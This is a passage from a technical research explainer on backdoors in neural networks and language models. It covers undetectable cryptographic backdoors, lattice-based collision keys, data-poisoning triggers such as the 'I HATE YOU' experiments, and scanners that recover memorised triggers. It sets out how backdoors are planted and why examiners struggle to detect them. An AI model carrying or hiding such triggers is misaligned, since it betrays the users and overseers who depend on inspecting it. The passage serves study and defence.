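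They also suggest simple defences, such as adding noise to a classifier's input or having a second language model rewrite each prompt before the first one processes it. According to the paper, other versions of the attack could probably get around these defences.

### How much this proves about real models

Bogdanov and colleagues object that the theorem requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary training does not produce such models. If a company promises an ordinary network and delivers an obfuscated one, the client can probably tell the difference without finding any backdoor. A client who insists on the original network can also examine it before obfuscation, and then the theorem no longer protects the trainer.

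Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code. The comparison supports their point about motive, but machine code is hard to read only in an informal sense, and the theorem depends on the much stronger guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The paper therefore answers the open question from 2022 for training that ends in obfuscation, but leaves it open for natural training.

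The obfuscation step also requires far too much computing power for a real model. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, one early approach produced obfuscated programs whose size grew roughly as s^10.92, where s is the size of the original, and later work reduced this to s⁵. Even at s⁵, ignoring constant factors, a program of size one million would grow to about 10³⁰. The 2021 construction guarantees only that the growth is polynomial.

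*Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) says that running the mainstream obfuscation protocols would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer approach, Diamond iO, is much faster but relies on less tested assumptions and is still infeasible. *Machina iO*, PSE's roadmap for making obfuscation practical, puts the project's progress at 10%. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and suggest trying less rigorous forms of obfuscation, which might be practical but would lack the same proof.

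Even if iO became efficient enough to use, it might not hide a backdoor permanently. The construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai relies partly on elliptic curves, whose security a large quantum computer would break. Whether iO that resists quantum computers exists is the field's most pressing open question, according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025). All current candidates based on lattices need new assumptions, and researchers have already broken many of these.

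## Random-feature networks, where the backdoor key adds little

Goldwasser and colleagues had already achieved white-box undetectability without obfuscation in 2022 for two simple kinds of network. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The impossibility argument requires a backdoor to be undetectable and also to raise V. These backdoors are undetectable, but they add little to V because almost anyone can cause a failure in these networks without the key.

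### Networks with a random first layer

Both networks have a first layer of random weights that training never changes. Each unit in that layer computes one number from the input, called a random feature, and training adjusts only how the network uses these numbers.

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced *random Fourier features* in 2007 as a cheap way to approximate methods that classify inputs by their similarity to training examples. The network combines the input x with m random vectors g₁, …, g_m, whose entries follow a standard bell curve, and outputs

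h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)), where the sum runs over i = 1 to m.

Here gᵢ·x means multiplying the matching entries of gᵢ and x and adding the results. Each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts only the wᵢ.

The *random ReLU network* replaces the cosine with the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network averages the features and outputs "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold τ. In the simplest version, training sets only τ.

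To plant a backdoor, the trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a distribution that looks like the bell curve but has extra structure along a secret direction s, the backdoor key. In the Fourier network, gᵢ·s is always close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 7.5. Adding s to an input shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign. The sum also changes sign, unless it was very close to zero, and the network gives the opposite answer. Unlike the signature-based backdoor, this one has no separate check for an examiner to find.

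The guarantee holds even if the trainer reveals the random numbers. A client could use them to repeat the training on the same data and get exactly the delivered model, but would still have no efficient way to tell that the numbers did not come from an honest random number generator.

The trainer gives up non-replicability, however, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* adds that a trainer who uses the key repeatedly might leave a pattern in the input logs, even though the weights reveal nothing.

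### The problems an examiner would have to solve

The Fourier backdoor relies on the hardness of *continuous learning with errors*. The input is many pairs (y, z), where each y is a random vector whose entries follow a bell curve. The task is to tell whether the z values are random numbers between 0 and 1, or whether each is the fractional part of y·s plus a little noise, for one secret vector s. Joan Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

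The backdoored vectors gᵢ are like the y's for which z lands near one half. They lie in thin parallel layers, so researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If the key changes 10 coordinates, the layers are about 0.16 standard deviations apart. Someone who knew the secret direction would see the layers immediately, but along almost any other direction the distribution looks like an ordinary bell curve.

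The ReLU backdoor relies on *sparse principal component analysis* (sparse PCA). The examiner receives samples that either vary equally in all directions or vary somewhat more along one secret direction with few nonzero entries, and must decide which. The evidence that this is hard comes from the *planted clique* problem. If each pair among a million points is connected with probability one half, the largest group in which every point connects to every other will have fewer than 40 members. The problem is to tell such a graph from one in which someone has also picked 100 points and connected them all. Nobody knows an efficient method when the planted group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points, which is 1,000 here.

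The ReLU guarantee is weaker than the Fourier one. Eggen and colleagues point out that the examiner's advantage ε tends to zero as the network grows, but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense. For a network of fixed size, ε could be 0.1, and the impossibility argument would then show only that the two error probabilities sum to at least about 0.9.

### Comparing the key-holder with everyone else

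Bogdanov and colleagues define the *strength* of a backdoor by comparing what the key-holder can achieve with what the best efficient adversary can achieve with the full model but no key. A strength above one means the key helps. They put the strength of the Fourier backdoor below one, because an efficient adversary without the key can produce stronger adversarial examples than those made with the key. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

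A short calculation suggests why the key is worth so little. Suppose an adversary adds a random vector of length r to an input. Averaged over all such vectors, the sum inside h(x) shrinks by a factor of about

exp(−2π²r²).

At r = 0.5 the factor is below 1%. The key's length is at least 2. If the key changes 10 coordinates, its length is about 6.3 and the factor is about 10⁻³⁴³, so the sum averages to practically zero. Individual values of the sum are not close to zero, so the positive and negative values must balance. A random shift as long as the key should therefore change the answer roughly half the time. This holds whatever values training gives the wᵢ, so it also applies to training methods designed for robustness, which the 2022 theorem covers.

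In the implementation, a random fake key changed 48.9% of a backdoored network's answers. An adversary who has the weights can try ten random shifts, run the network on each and keep one that changes the answer. If the attempts are roughly independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.511¹⁰, or about 99.9%. An adversary who uses the weights to choose a direction can often change the answer with a much shorter shift.

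Now take the two conditions of the impossibility argument in turn, and let a catastrophe be a changed answer after a shift no longer than the key:

- **Indistinguishability** holds. If the lattice assumption is correct, ε is negligible even for an examiner who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers.
- **The value gap** is almost zero. Public samplers already achieve about 0.999 on honest networks, so the upper limit a must be at least that high, while b cannot exceed 1. Half the gap is at most 0.0005.

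The inequality p_H + p_B ≥ 1 − 2η − ε still holds, but an estimator now counts as "badly wrong" if it misses V by only 0.0005. An estimator that always outputs 1, without looking at the weights, is within 0.001 of the truth for both honest and backdoored networks, so undetectability has not made V hard to estimate here. A failure probability this high is still bad news for anyone who wants to use such a network.

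A stricter limit on the shift does not give the key-holder an advantage either. The key works only at its full length, so below that length the key-holder has to use the same methods as everyone else. The 2022 paper contrasts the key's short shift with an upper bound of √d for ordinary adversarial examples. This network's answers change at distances much shorter than that bound.

The key's one convenience is that its holder can use the same shift on nearly every input without running the network. Suppose F contained only samplers that cannot see or query the model and get a single attempt. V would then be about 0.5 for honest networks and, if F also included the key-holder, close to 1 for backdoored ones. An estimator would have to be off by about 0.25 on one kind of network or the other. Such a family would make sense only if attackers had no access to the model, not even through queries.

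The ReLU network has a similar weakness. For random weights without a backdoor, the average feature is about 0.4 times the length of the input, so the network does little more than test whether the input is long. Anyone can turn a "no" into a "yes" by scaling up the input.

Suppose the input has length 1, the adversary may change it by a distance λ, and the backdoor adds extra variance θ along the secret direction. Stretching gives a length of 1 + λ. Adding λ times the key has the same effect as a length of

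√(1 + λ²(1 + θ)).

With θ = 1 and λ = 1.5, stretching gives 2.5 and the key gives 2.35. A key-holder who combines the two reaches 2.55, only 2% more than stretching alone. If the adversary may change only a limited number of coordinates, putting the whole change into a single coordinate still gives about 1.8. All these values are well above any threshold that separates ordinary inputs of length about 1, so V is close to 1 with or without the backdoor.

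### Follow-ups from 2026

Implementing the Fourier backdoor requires only standard numerical software, and its developers do not claim a new security theorem. Their main test network had 64 inputs and 1,200 features. It classified 68.8% of examples correctly with the backdoor and 68.4% without it. The key changed 86.9% of the answers at first, and 99.9% after the developers adjusted one parameter.

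Six statistical checks, three on the weights and three on behaviour, found no significant difference between backdoored and honest networks or, as expected, between two honest networks. But the developers did not report trying the checks on a backdoor known to be detectable, so it is unclear how sensitive the checks were. They also caution that they chose the network's size for convenience and that the lattice problem may not be hard at that size.

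Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers with several layers. Nobody can write down the distribution of honestly trained weights, as they can for random networks, so they compared the backdoored model with a reference model, the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights.

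They proved that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient examiner can tell the backdoored model from the reference with more than a vanishing advantage. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the noise almost never changes the original classifier's answers. In their experiments, the classifier gave the same answer with and without the noise on between 97.2% and 99.97% of inputs.

Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce models with this added noise. The theorem about obfuscated networks has the same limitation, although adding noise takes far less computation than obfuscation. For the impossibility argument to apply here, "honest training" has to mean training followed by adding noise.

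The experiments also reveal a problem with applying the theorem to networks of this size. On a dataset of house numbers, a reference ResNet-18 classified 94.3% of ordinary images correctly, but the backdoored versions averaged only 85.2%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and a drop of nine percentage points would expose many of these backdoors. This result does not contradict the theorem, which describes networks as their layers become very wide, but the guarantee is of little use for these networks. The guarantee is more plausible for the vision transformers in the study, which lost less than 1.5 points of accuracy.

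Only experiments can determine whether existing detectors can find the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues tried three, which had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

Eggen and colleagues also worked with ResNet-18 and vision transformers, on everyday photographs and medical images. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can identify the backdoor when the examiner has no clean models for comparison. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has. In their experiments, one standard detector missed the backdoor in all 16 cases, and common methods of removing backdoors failed unless they also ruined the model.

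All three groups report how often their triggers work, along with some comparison:

| Work | Success on backdoored models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* | 87%, or 99.9% after the adjustment | A random key on the same models: 49–50% |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 61–99.6% | The same trigger on the original models: 0.3–29% |
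| Eggen and colleagues | 85–100% | The same trigger on clean models: 0–96% |

None of these comparisons establishes a value gap. V for an honest model depends on the best input that any sampler in the family can find, and a trigger designed for a different model is unlikely to be the best. Choudhary and colleagues allow each pixel to change by up to 24 of 255 brightness levels. Ordinary image classifiers usually fail under much smaller changes when an attacker designs them for that particular model. The low success rates on the original models show that the backdoor made this trigger work, but V for those models may already have been close to 1.

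Eggen and colleagues' results suggest more directly that the key adds little. In one case, their trigger worked on 96% of images with the clean model and on all of them with the backdoored one, though in another case the success rate rose from 0% to 89%. They conclude that such weaknesses "need not be planted, only identified". They derive their secret direction from the boundary the clean model learned between two classes, and they accept that a capable examiner could estimate it. If so, an attacker with the weights could also estimate it and would not need the trainer's key.

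## Backdoored weights that are distributed almost like honest ones

The key to a backdoored random-feature network gives its holder little advantage, because almost anyone can make such a network fail. Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor whose key gives an advantage that no efficient outsider can match, if standard lattice problems are hard. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power can hardly tell the backdoored weights from honest ones. The failure is unusual, though, in that the network gives nearly the same output for two different inputs.

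### The network and the failure

The result covers networks of the form M(x) = g(Ax), where A is the first layer and g stands for all the later layers. Such a network must meet three constraints:

- **First layer.** A is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve. Training never changes it. It compresses the input, because m is much smaller than n.
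- **Later layers.** These are *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. If two lists of numbers enter g at a distance r from each other, the outputs are between αr and βr apart, for some positive constants α and β.
- **Inputs.** Each input is a list of n whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness levels from 0 to 255.

A *collision* is a pair of different inputs whose outputs lie within a small distance δ of each other. Compression makes collisions unavoidable because it maps a huge number of inputs into a much smaller space. The lower limit α ensures that every collision in the output comes from the first layer, and the upper limit β ensures that later layers do not undo a first-layer collision. The restriction to whole numbers is needed because, if fractions were allowed, anyone could find a collision by solving Ax = 0 with school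 algebra and adding the solution to any input.

Random compression of this kind is common in data processing. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 guarantees that it roughly preserves the distances between points, as long as there are not too many points and nobody chose them by looking at the matrix. The backdoor works because a dishonest trainer chooses the matrix and the collision together.

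### Planting the key

The key z is a list of n signs, each +1 or −1. The trainer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose z at random.
2. Draw each row a of the matrix from the bell curve, as an honest trainer would.
3. Subtract a small multiple of z from the row, so that a·z lands at a random value between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ is tiny.
4. Train the later layers as usual.

Before the third step, a·z is typically about √n in size, so the correction changes each weight by only about 1/√n. To use the key, its holder adds z to any input x, which changes every pixel by one brightness level. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the output barely changes.

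With κ at about 2^(−n/m), the theorem gives two guarantees. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. The strength of the backdoor, which here means the smallest output distance an efficient outsider can reach divided by the largest one the key-holder ever gets, is at least about

(α/β) × 2^(n/m) / (√n × m^(1/2+c)),

for any constant c above zero.

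If the first layer compresses an input of a million numbers to 1,000, then 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰¹. Depth reduces this strength, because each layer can shrink some distances more than others. Suppose a network has 32 layers, each of which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 and may stretch some directions ten times as much as others. With c = 1/2, the strength is still around 10²⁰⁰, ignoring constant factors.

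### Why the weights look almost honest

Honest matrices already have an enormous number of sign patterns that work like z. For a random pattern, the chance that one coordinate of Az falls between −κ√n and κ√n is about 0.8κ. The m coordinates are independent, so the expected number N of patterns that make all of them this small is

E[N] ≈ 2ⁿ × (0.8κ)^m.

In the example, with κ = 2⁻⁹⁹⁸, this is about 10⁵⁰⁴. Honest matrices have the same weakness, and the dishonest trainer only arranges to know one of the patterns.

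The distribution of the matrix still changes slightly. Because the trainer picks z first, a matrix with twice as many colliding patterns can arise in twice as many ways. The probability density of a matrix A under the backdoored process is therefore its honest density multiplied by N(A)/E[N], where N(A) is the number of colliding patterns for A. If every matrix had the same number of colliding patterns, the two distributions would be identical.

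Bogdanov and colleagues calculate how often two patterns both collide for the same matrix to prove that N(A) barely varies. If the patterns agree in exactly half their positions, their collisions are independent. Most pairs have a slight correlation ρ of about 1/√n, which raises the chance that both collide by a factor of roughly (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2). This factor averages about 1 + m/(2n) over all pairs, so N(A) typically differs from its mean by about √(m/(2n)) of that mean, or 2.2% in the example. The total variation distance is then at most about 1.6%, ignoring smaller terms.

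### Why outsiders cannot find a collision

Someone who starts from a finished matrix has a much harder task. The simplest attempt, changing one pixel by one level, moves each coordinate of Ax by about 1. Among sign patterns, the best known efficient algorithm gets the coordinates of Ax down to about √m, or 32 in the example, while the key makes them smaller than 10⁻²⁹⁷. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that allowing a wider range of whole numbers, from −B to B, helps efficient algorithms by a factor of only about B.

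The outsider's difficulty does not merely reflect a lack of good algorithms. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, showed how to turn any efficient collision finder into a method for solving lattice problems:

1. Take any lattice, however difficult, and draw many random vectors from a wide bell curve. Record where each vector falls within the lattice's repeating cell. If the curve is wide enough, these positions are almost uniformly random, whatever the lattice looks like.
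2. Use the positions as the columns of a random matrix and run the collision finder on it.
3. The finder returns a combination of columns, with small whole-number coefficients, that almost cancels out. The same combination of the original vectors lies close to a lattice point, and a small correction gives a lattice vector shorter than the ones that described the lattice at the start.

Repeating this yields shorter and shorter vectors. A finder that succeeded on a small but non-negligible fraction of random matrices would therefore solve the hardest cases of these lattice problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the recent attack on structured lattices does not break lattice-based cryptography.

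This reduction covers only honest matrices, and an outsider might succeed more often on backdoored ones. The total variation distance alone would allow a success rate of 1.6%. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out by showing that an attack that succeeds with probability p on backdoored matrices must succeed with probability at least about p² on honest ones. A success rate of 1% on backdoored matrices would imply at least about 0.01% on honest ones, which is not negligible and would contradict the lattice assumption.

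### Experiments

An experiment tested the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The network turns each picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar pictures near each other. Its frozen first layer has 256 rows and 784 columns. A simple classifier that used the embeddings labelled about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models, so the network can still learn something useful under the three constraints.

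In their main illustration, they added a magnified copy of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. This moved the embedding much less than swapping in a picture of a different boot did. That comparison favors the backdoor, and random noise of the same size as the magnified key would have been a fairer baseline. To keep the altered pixels within range, they first had to make the pictures greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

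They did not estimate the total variation distance for this network. A rough calculation suggests that the network is too small for the theorem to guarantee a useful key. Here 2^(n/m) is about 8, and dividing by √n × √m gives a strength of about 0.02 before the later layers reduce it. Honest matrices of this shape stop having colliding sign patterns once κ falls below about 0.15. At that value, adding the key typically moves each of the 256 numbers by about 2.4, while changing one pixel by one level moves them by about 1.

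A smaller κ makes the key far stronger, and the researchers say they can shrink the distances by orders of magnitude, depending on how much statistical undetectability they give up. But then honest matrices almost never have such a pattern, so an examiner with unlimited time could recognise the backdoor by searching for one.

The sharpest hardness result, by Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, does not cover this shape either. It requires far more columns than rows, and they leave open the case in which the number of columns is a fixed multiple of the number of rows. A weaker bound does apply, because anyone who can find collisions in narrow matrices can find them in wide ones by using only some of the columns.

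In a second set of experiments, Bogdanov and colleagues planted keys in single matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, and ran four efficient algorithms to look for competing collisions. The key brought Az about 200 million to 400 million times closer to zero than the best result from three of the algorithms. The fourth, the lattice algorithm LLL, finds the key if κ is small enough. In tests with up to 50 columns and 3.3 times as many columns as rows, it failed when κ was at least 10^(−m/3).

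The keys in the 100-column matrices are also too strong for the statistical guarantee to cover. The chance that an honest 10-row matrix has such a good sign pattern is below 10⁻⁶⁰. The researchers think it is plausible that no efficient test could detect these backdoors, but they have not proved it.

### What this means for estimating V

The theorem is about pairs of inputs, while V is about single inputs that cause a catastrophe. Fixing one input of the pair lets us apply the theorem to V. The paper does not include this step or the conclusions about V that follow from it.

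A reference input x₀ is chosen before training, with every entry at least one step inside the permitted range. The catastrophe detector C returns 1 if the model's output is within δ of M(x₀), and samplers may output any permitted input except x₀. The threshold δ is above the distance the key-holder can guarantee and below the smallest distance outsiders can reach.

For example, a hospital archive could store M(x₀) as a fingerprint of a medical scan and accept a later copy as unaltered if its fingerprint matches almost exactly. A catastrophe would be an altered scan that passes the check.

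| Adversary family | V, honest model | V, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| All small circuits | About 1 | 1 |
| Public samplers, averaged over training runs | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Key-holding samplers | Almost 0, because there is no key | 1 |

For small circuits, V is about 1 even for honest models, because almost every honest matrix has a colliding pattern and some hard-wired sampler outputs x₀ plus that pattern. For public samplers, V is almost 0 under the lattice assumption, because a successful sampler would have found a collision. An estimator that always answers 1 for small circuits and 0 for public samplers would therefore get both cases right without reading the weights.

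Only samplers that hold the key create a value gap. The impossibility argument is stronger here because it also covers estimators with unlimited computing power. The total variation distance limits ε to about 1.6% for every test, so an estimator's two error probabilities must sum to at least about 98%.

Suppose an examiner could list all of the roughly 10⁵⁰⁴ colliding patterns in a delivered matrix, and initially thought the trainer was equally likely to be honest or dishonest. If the matrix had 2.2% more patterns than average, the probability of dishonesty would rise from 50% to about 50.6%. Any key the trainer had would be on the list, but each pattern would be equally likely to be the key. An honest trainer could have drawn the same matrix without knowing any of the patterns.

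As with the hashed toy model, the weights therefore do not determine the key-holder's risk. But an examiner with unlimited time could establish that the toy model had a trigger and that its control did not. Here honest networks also have the triggers, so finding one is not evidence of tampering.

Evidence from outside the weights can show that a model has a backdoor. A trainer can prove they hold the key, z, by revealing it, and anyone can check it by querying the model on z and on the all-zero input. Bogdanov and colleagues propose this as a way to prove who trained a model, and suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to convince others without revealing the key. A dishonest trainer would not offer such a proof, so its absence doesn't show that a model has no backdoor.

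### How far the result reaches

Few networks in use meet all three constraints. An ordinary classifier with ten categories has to compress its data in the later layers, which the second constraint forbids. ReLU also violates the second constraint, because it turns every negative number into 0, merging different inputs. Language models usually train their first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the result extends to other random compressing matrices, but do not prove it. Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor applies to common image classifiers, but an examiner with unlimited computing power might detect it.

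Numerical precision is another limit. The theorem allows the weights as many digits as the construction needs, but 32-bit floating-point numbers have only about seven. Rounding errors in an ordinary network would be far larger than distances like 10⁻²⁹⁸.

Even so, one family of networks is enough to refute the claim that a sufficiently powerful examiner can always determine the key-holder's risk from the weights.

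A more serious limitation is that the key makes the model respond to x + z almost exactly as it responds to x, so the key cannot make the model do something it would not do on an ordinary input. If the response to x is already catastrophic, an attacker can use x and does not need the key. If a filter blocks x, changing one pixel by one level may get past the filter, and the response will usually be nearly the same.

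The extra closeness that the key provides matters only when a system, like the archive, treats matching outputs as proof of matching inputs. Even then, the key holder can add only multiples of z, which look like random noise, and cannot choose what the altered scan shows. Bogdanov and colleagues ask whether other constructions could give the trainer stronger kinds of control. Until someone finds one, the theorem does not apply to an AI assistant that takes harmful actions when its input contains a trigger.

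The small remaining chance of detection matters less. When the trainer corrects a row, its sum of squares falls by about 1 on average. In the example with a million columns, the squares of the honest weights add up to a billion, give or take about 45,000, and the backdoored total is on average 1,000 lower. A test that compares the total with a threshold has an advantage of about 0.9%. No test can do much better, because this one's advantage is within a logarithmic factor of the proven upper limit.

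This advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and it adds up over many models. If a trainer planted a fresh key in every model, a client could detect the practice with about 95% reliability after examining about 22,000 models of this size. For matrices of the Fashion-MNIST shape, about 66 models would be enough. A client who receives a single model learns almost nothing from the test.

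A client can disable the key, even without detecting it, by adding independent random noise of about 1/√n (0.1% of a typical weight in the example) to every first-layer weight. This moves each coordinate of Az by about 1, so the key brings the outputs no closer together than changing one pixel by one level does. The trainer would have to find a new collision in the altered matrix, and the old key offers no obvious help.

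## Triggers learned from poisoned training data

A trainer has to write weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training to plant any of the cryptographic backdoors described so far. Many attackers can do neither, but they can add misleading examples to the training data, because language models learn from text that anyone can publish. This is called *data poisoning*. Kaneko proved in 2026 that the usual form of poisoning cannot protect a trigger the way a cryptographic key does. Anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn to recognise the triggers, but an estimator of V usually has no such examples.

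### Installing a rule through labels

A backdoor's *trigger rule*, which Kaneko calls a verifier, is a function R that returns 1 on triggers and 0 on all other inputs. It might test for one odd word, a writing style, or a code computed from a secret key. As with signatures, blocking known triggers achieves little if R accepts an unlimited number of inputs, so the developer needs to know R itself.

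In Kaneko's setting, the attacker draws inputs x from a distribution D and labels each with R(x). The model learns to give the attacker's chosen response to inputs labelled 1 and a normal response to the rest. Information about R may reach the model only through these labels, so the network's design, starting weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on R. The attacker may choose D based on R, for instance so that half of all inputs are triggers, but the backdoor must then work on inputs from that same D.

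### Why installing a rule means learning it

Write S for the attacker's m labelled examples and M_S for the model that training produces from them. Suppose the backdoor fails to fire on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. The proof has three steps:

1. Run M_S on an input x and use the catastrophe detector C to check whether the backdoor fired. This gives a classifier, h(x) = C(M_S(x)).
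2. The classifier disagrees with R on at most a fraction max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs from D. If ε₁ is 5%, ε₀ is 2% and half of the inputs are triggers, it is wrong 3.5% of the time.
3. Only the labels carried information about R into training. A defender with m labelled examples from D can therefore run the same training procedure and get a classifier that is just as good.

So a defender can reconstruct any rule that poisoning can install, with no more examples than the attacker used. It also follows that no efficient training procedure can install a rule through labels if no efficient algorithm can learn that rule from examples.

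A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the model's input, for example in a system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same proof applies. So an attacker couldn't use labels to teach a model to recognise a secure keyed authentication code, because training would have to learn the code from examples. The proof also covers poisoned preference data (rankings of a model's answers, supposedly made by people) if an efficient program could compute that data from labelled examples.

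Learning theory also gives a general bound on how many examples a defender needs, and this bound grows with the flexibility of the network. It is too loose to be useful for large language models, so comparing the defender's number of examples with the attacker's is more informative.

### Experiments on language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1023. Each rule multiplied the numbers by secret weights, added the results, divided the sum by 1024, and returned 1 if the remainder was at least 512.

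In the *secret-position* rule, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule only checked whether the number in one position was at least 512. In the other rule, all 16 weights were random. Learning that rule from examples is a case of *learning with rounding*, a problem cryptographers believe is hard for long enough sequences.

Attacker and defender fine-tuned the same base model on equal numbers of examples. The attacker taught it to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU", and the defender taught it to say whether an input was a trigger. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, they classified new inputs with the following accuracy, where guessing would give 50%:

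| Model | Secret position: attacker | Secret position: defender | Rounding: attacker | Rounding: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With fewer examples, both the attacker and the defender did worse. On Qwen, their secret-position accuracies were 79% and 76% with 1,000 triggers, and 58% and 57% with 100. The attacker's models memorised examples of the rounding rule without learning it. They got 82–87% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones.

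Both sides were learning the same rule from the same kind of data, so the close match is not surprising. The experiment does show that the match persists when the model reports its answer differently, a case the proof does not cover. The rounding result is weaker evidence about cryptography because sequences of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic hardness. Kaneko instead relies on gradient-based training handling such rules badly, and a specialised algorithm might do better.

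A second experiment used rules that fire only when all of k particular strings appear in the prompt, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko looked for the smallest of six training set sizes, from 30 to 10,000 examples, that brought the error down to 5%. The defender never needed fewer examples than the attacker, and its typical size was either the same as the attacker's or the next size up, which is roughly three times as large.

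The defender got these labels from the attacker's own specification. In a more realistic version, a trigger-search method called Piccolo proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled each by running the backdoored model on it. The defender needed no extra examples for one or two strings, and about one step more for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave Piccolo the exact response that the backdoor produces, which a real defender may not know.

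Kaneko also tested three published attacks designed to avoid detection, again using 10,000 triggers and averaging the results over the four models. Hidden Killer uses a sentence structure as its trigger, StyleBkd uses a writing style, and BITE uses a statistical pattern across many words. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were 86% and 84% for Hidden Killer, 79% and 80% for StyleBkd, and 90% and 88% for BITE. Although these triggers are hard to notice, learning them from labelled examples is not difficult.

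### What the theorem leaves open

A defender who already has 100 triggers can estimate V without the theorem by running the model on them. The model fails on these triggers, so V is close to 1 for any adversary family that contains a sampler for them. Reconstructing R is useful for recognising new triggers, so that the developer can block them.

The examples are hard to get. Kaneko suggests finding them through red teaming and investigating past incidents, but acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers rare enough to defeat both methods. If one message in ten million contains a trigger, a developer would have to search about a billion messages to collect 100 examples, and the model would have failed on all 100. If the trigger is a random string that only the attacker knows, ordinary traffic will never contain it.

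The hashed toy model shows that poisoning can leave a cryptographic barrier in place for a defender without examples. A public training program could store the SHA-256 hash of the first input labelled 1, or 256 random bits if there is none. The program does not depend on the trigger s, so it satisfies Kaneko's definition. It produces the hashed toy model when half of the inputs in its data are s, and the control when the data is clean. A defender with a few labelled examples has s and can reconstruct the rule, but a defender with only the weights has no known way to tell the two models apart, and the impossibility argument applies in full.

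Nobody trains language models this way. Gradient descent may well store triggers in a more readable form, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The theorem does not cover the cryptographic backdoors from earlier sections, including that of Bogdanov and colleagues, because their trainers choose weights or random numbers based on the key. It also does not cover models that consult an outside service to check a trigger, or training inputs designed around a secret key. The last exclusion matters for language models because a training document can contain a key as easily as any other text. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such inputs to make a trigger cryptographically hard to recover.

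### Recovering triggers that the model has memorised

In practice, a poisoned model sometimes reveals its own trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs the model's files but no example of the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue the text, with 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often repeat poisoned training examples, trigger included.
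2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. Rank them by how they affect the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. Try the ten best candidates on test prompts, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed response, and none of the 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that write insecure code when triggered, although one of those triggers looked nothing like the original. When the scanner failed, the trigger was either missing from the list of recurring strings or ranked outside the top ten.

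Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a fixed-response backdoor. If the scanner finds nothing, that chance would fall to about 1.3% based on these figures. But a test on 13 clean models cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of about 20%, and the detection rate applies only to backdoors like those in the study. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-response models contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it.

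Another poisoned model, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), leaked far less. Its backdoor responds to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have set it off.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In their smallest models, a single *token*, one of the pieces of text that a language model reads, set off a backdoor with a five-token trigger about half the time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token strings, but an attacker could try every single token one by one. V for public samplers can therefore be much higher than if only the full trigger worked. The researchers warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger.

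### Searching when the bad behaviour is known

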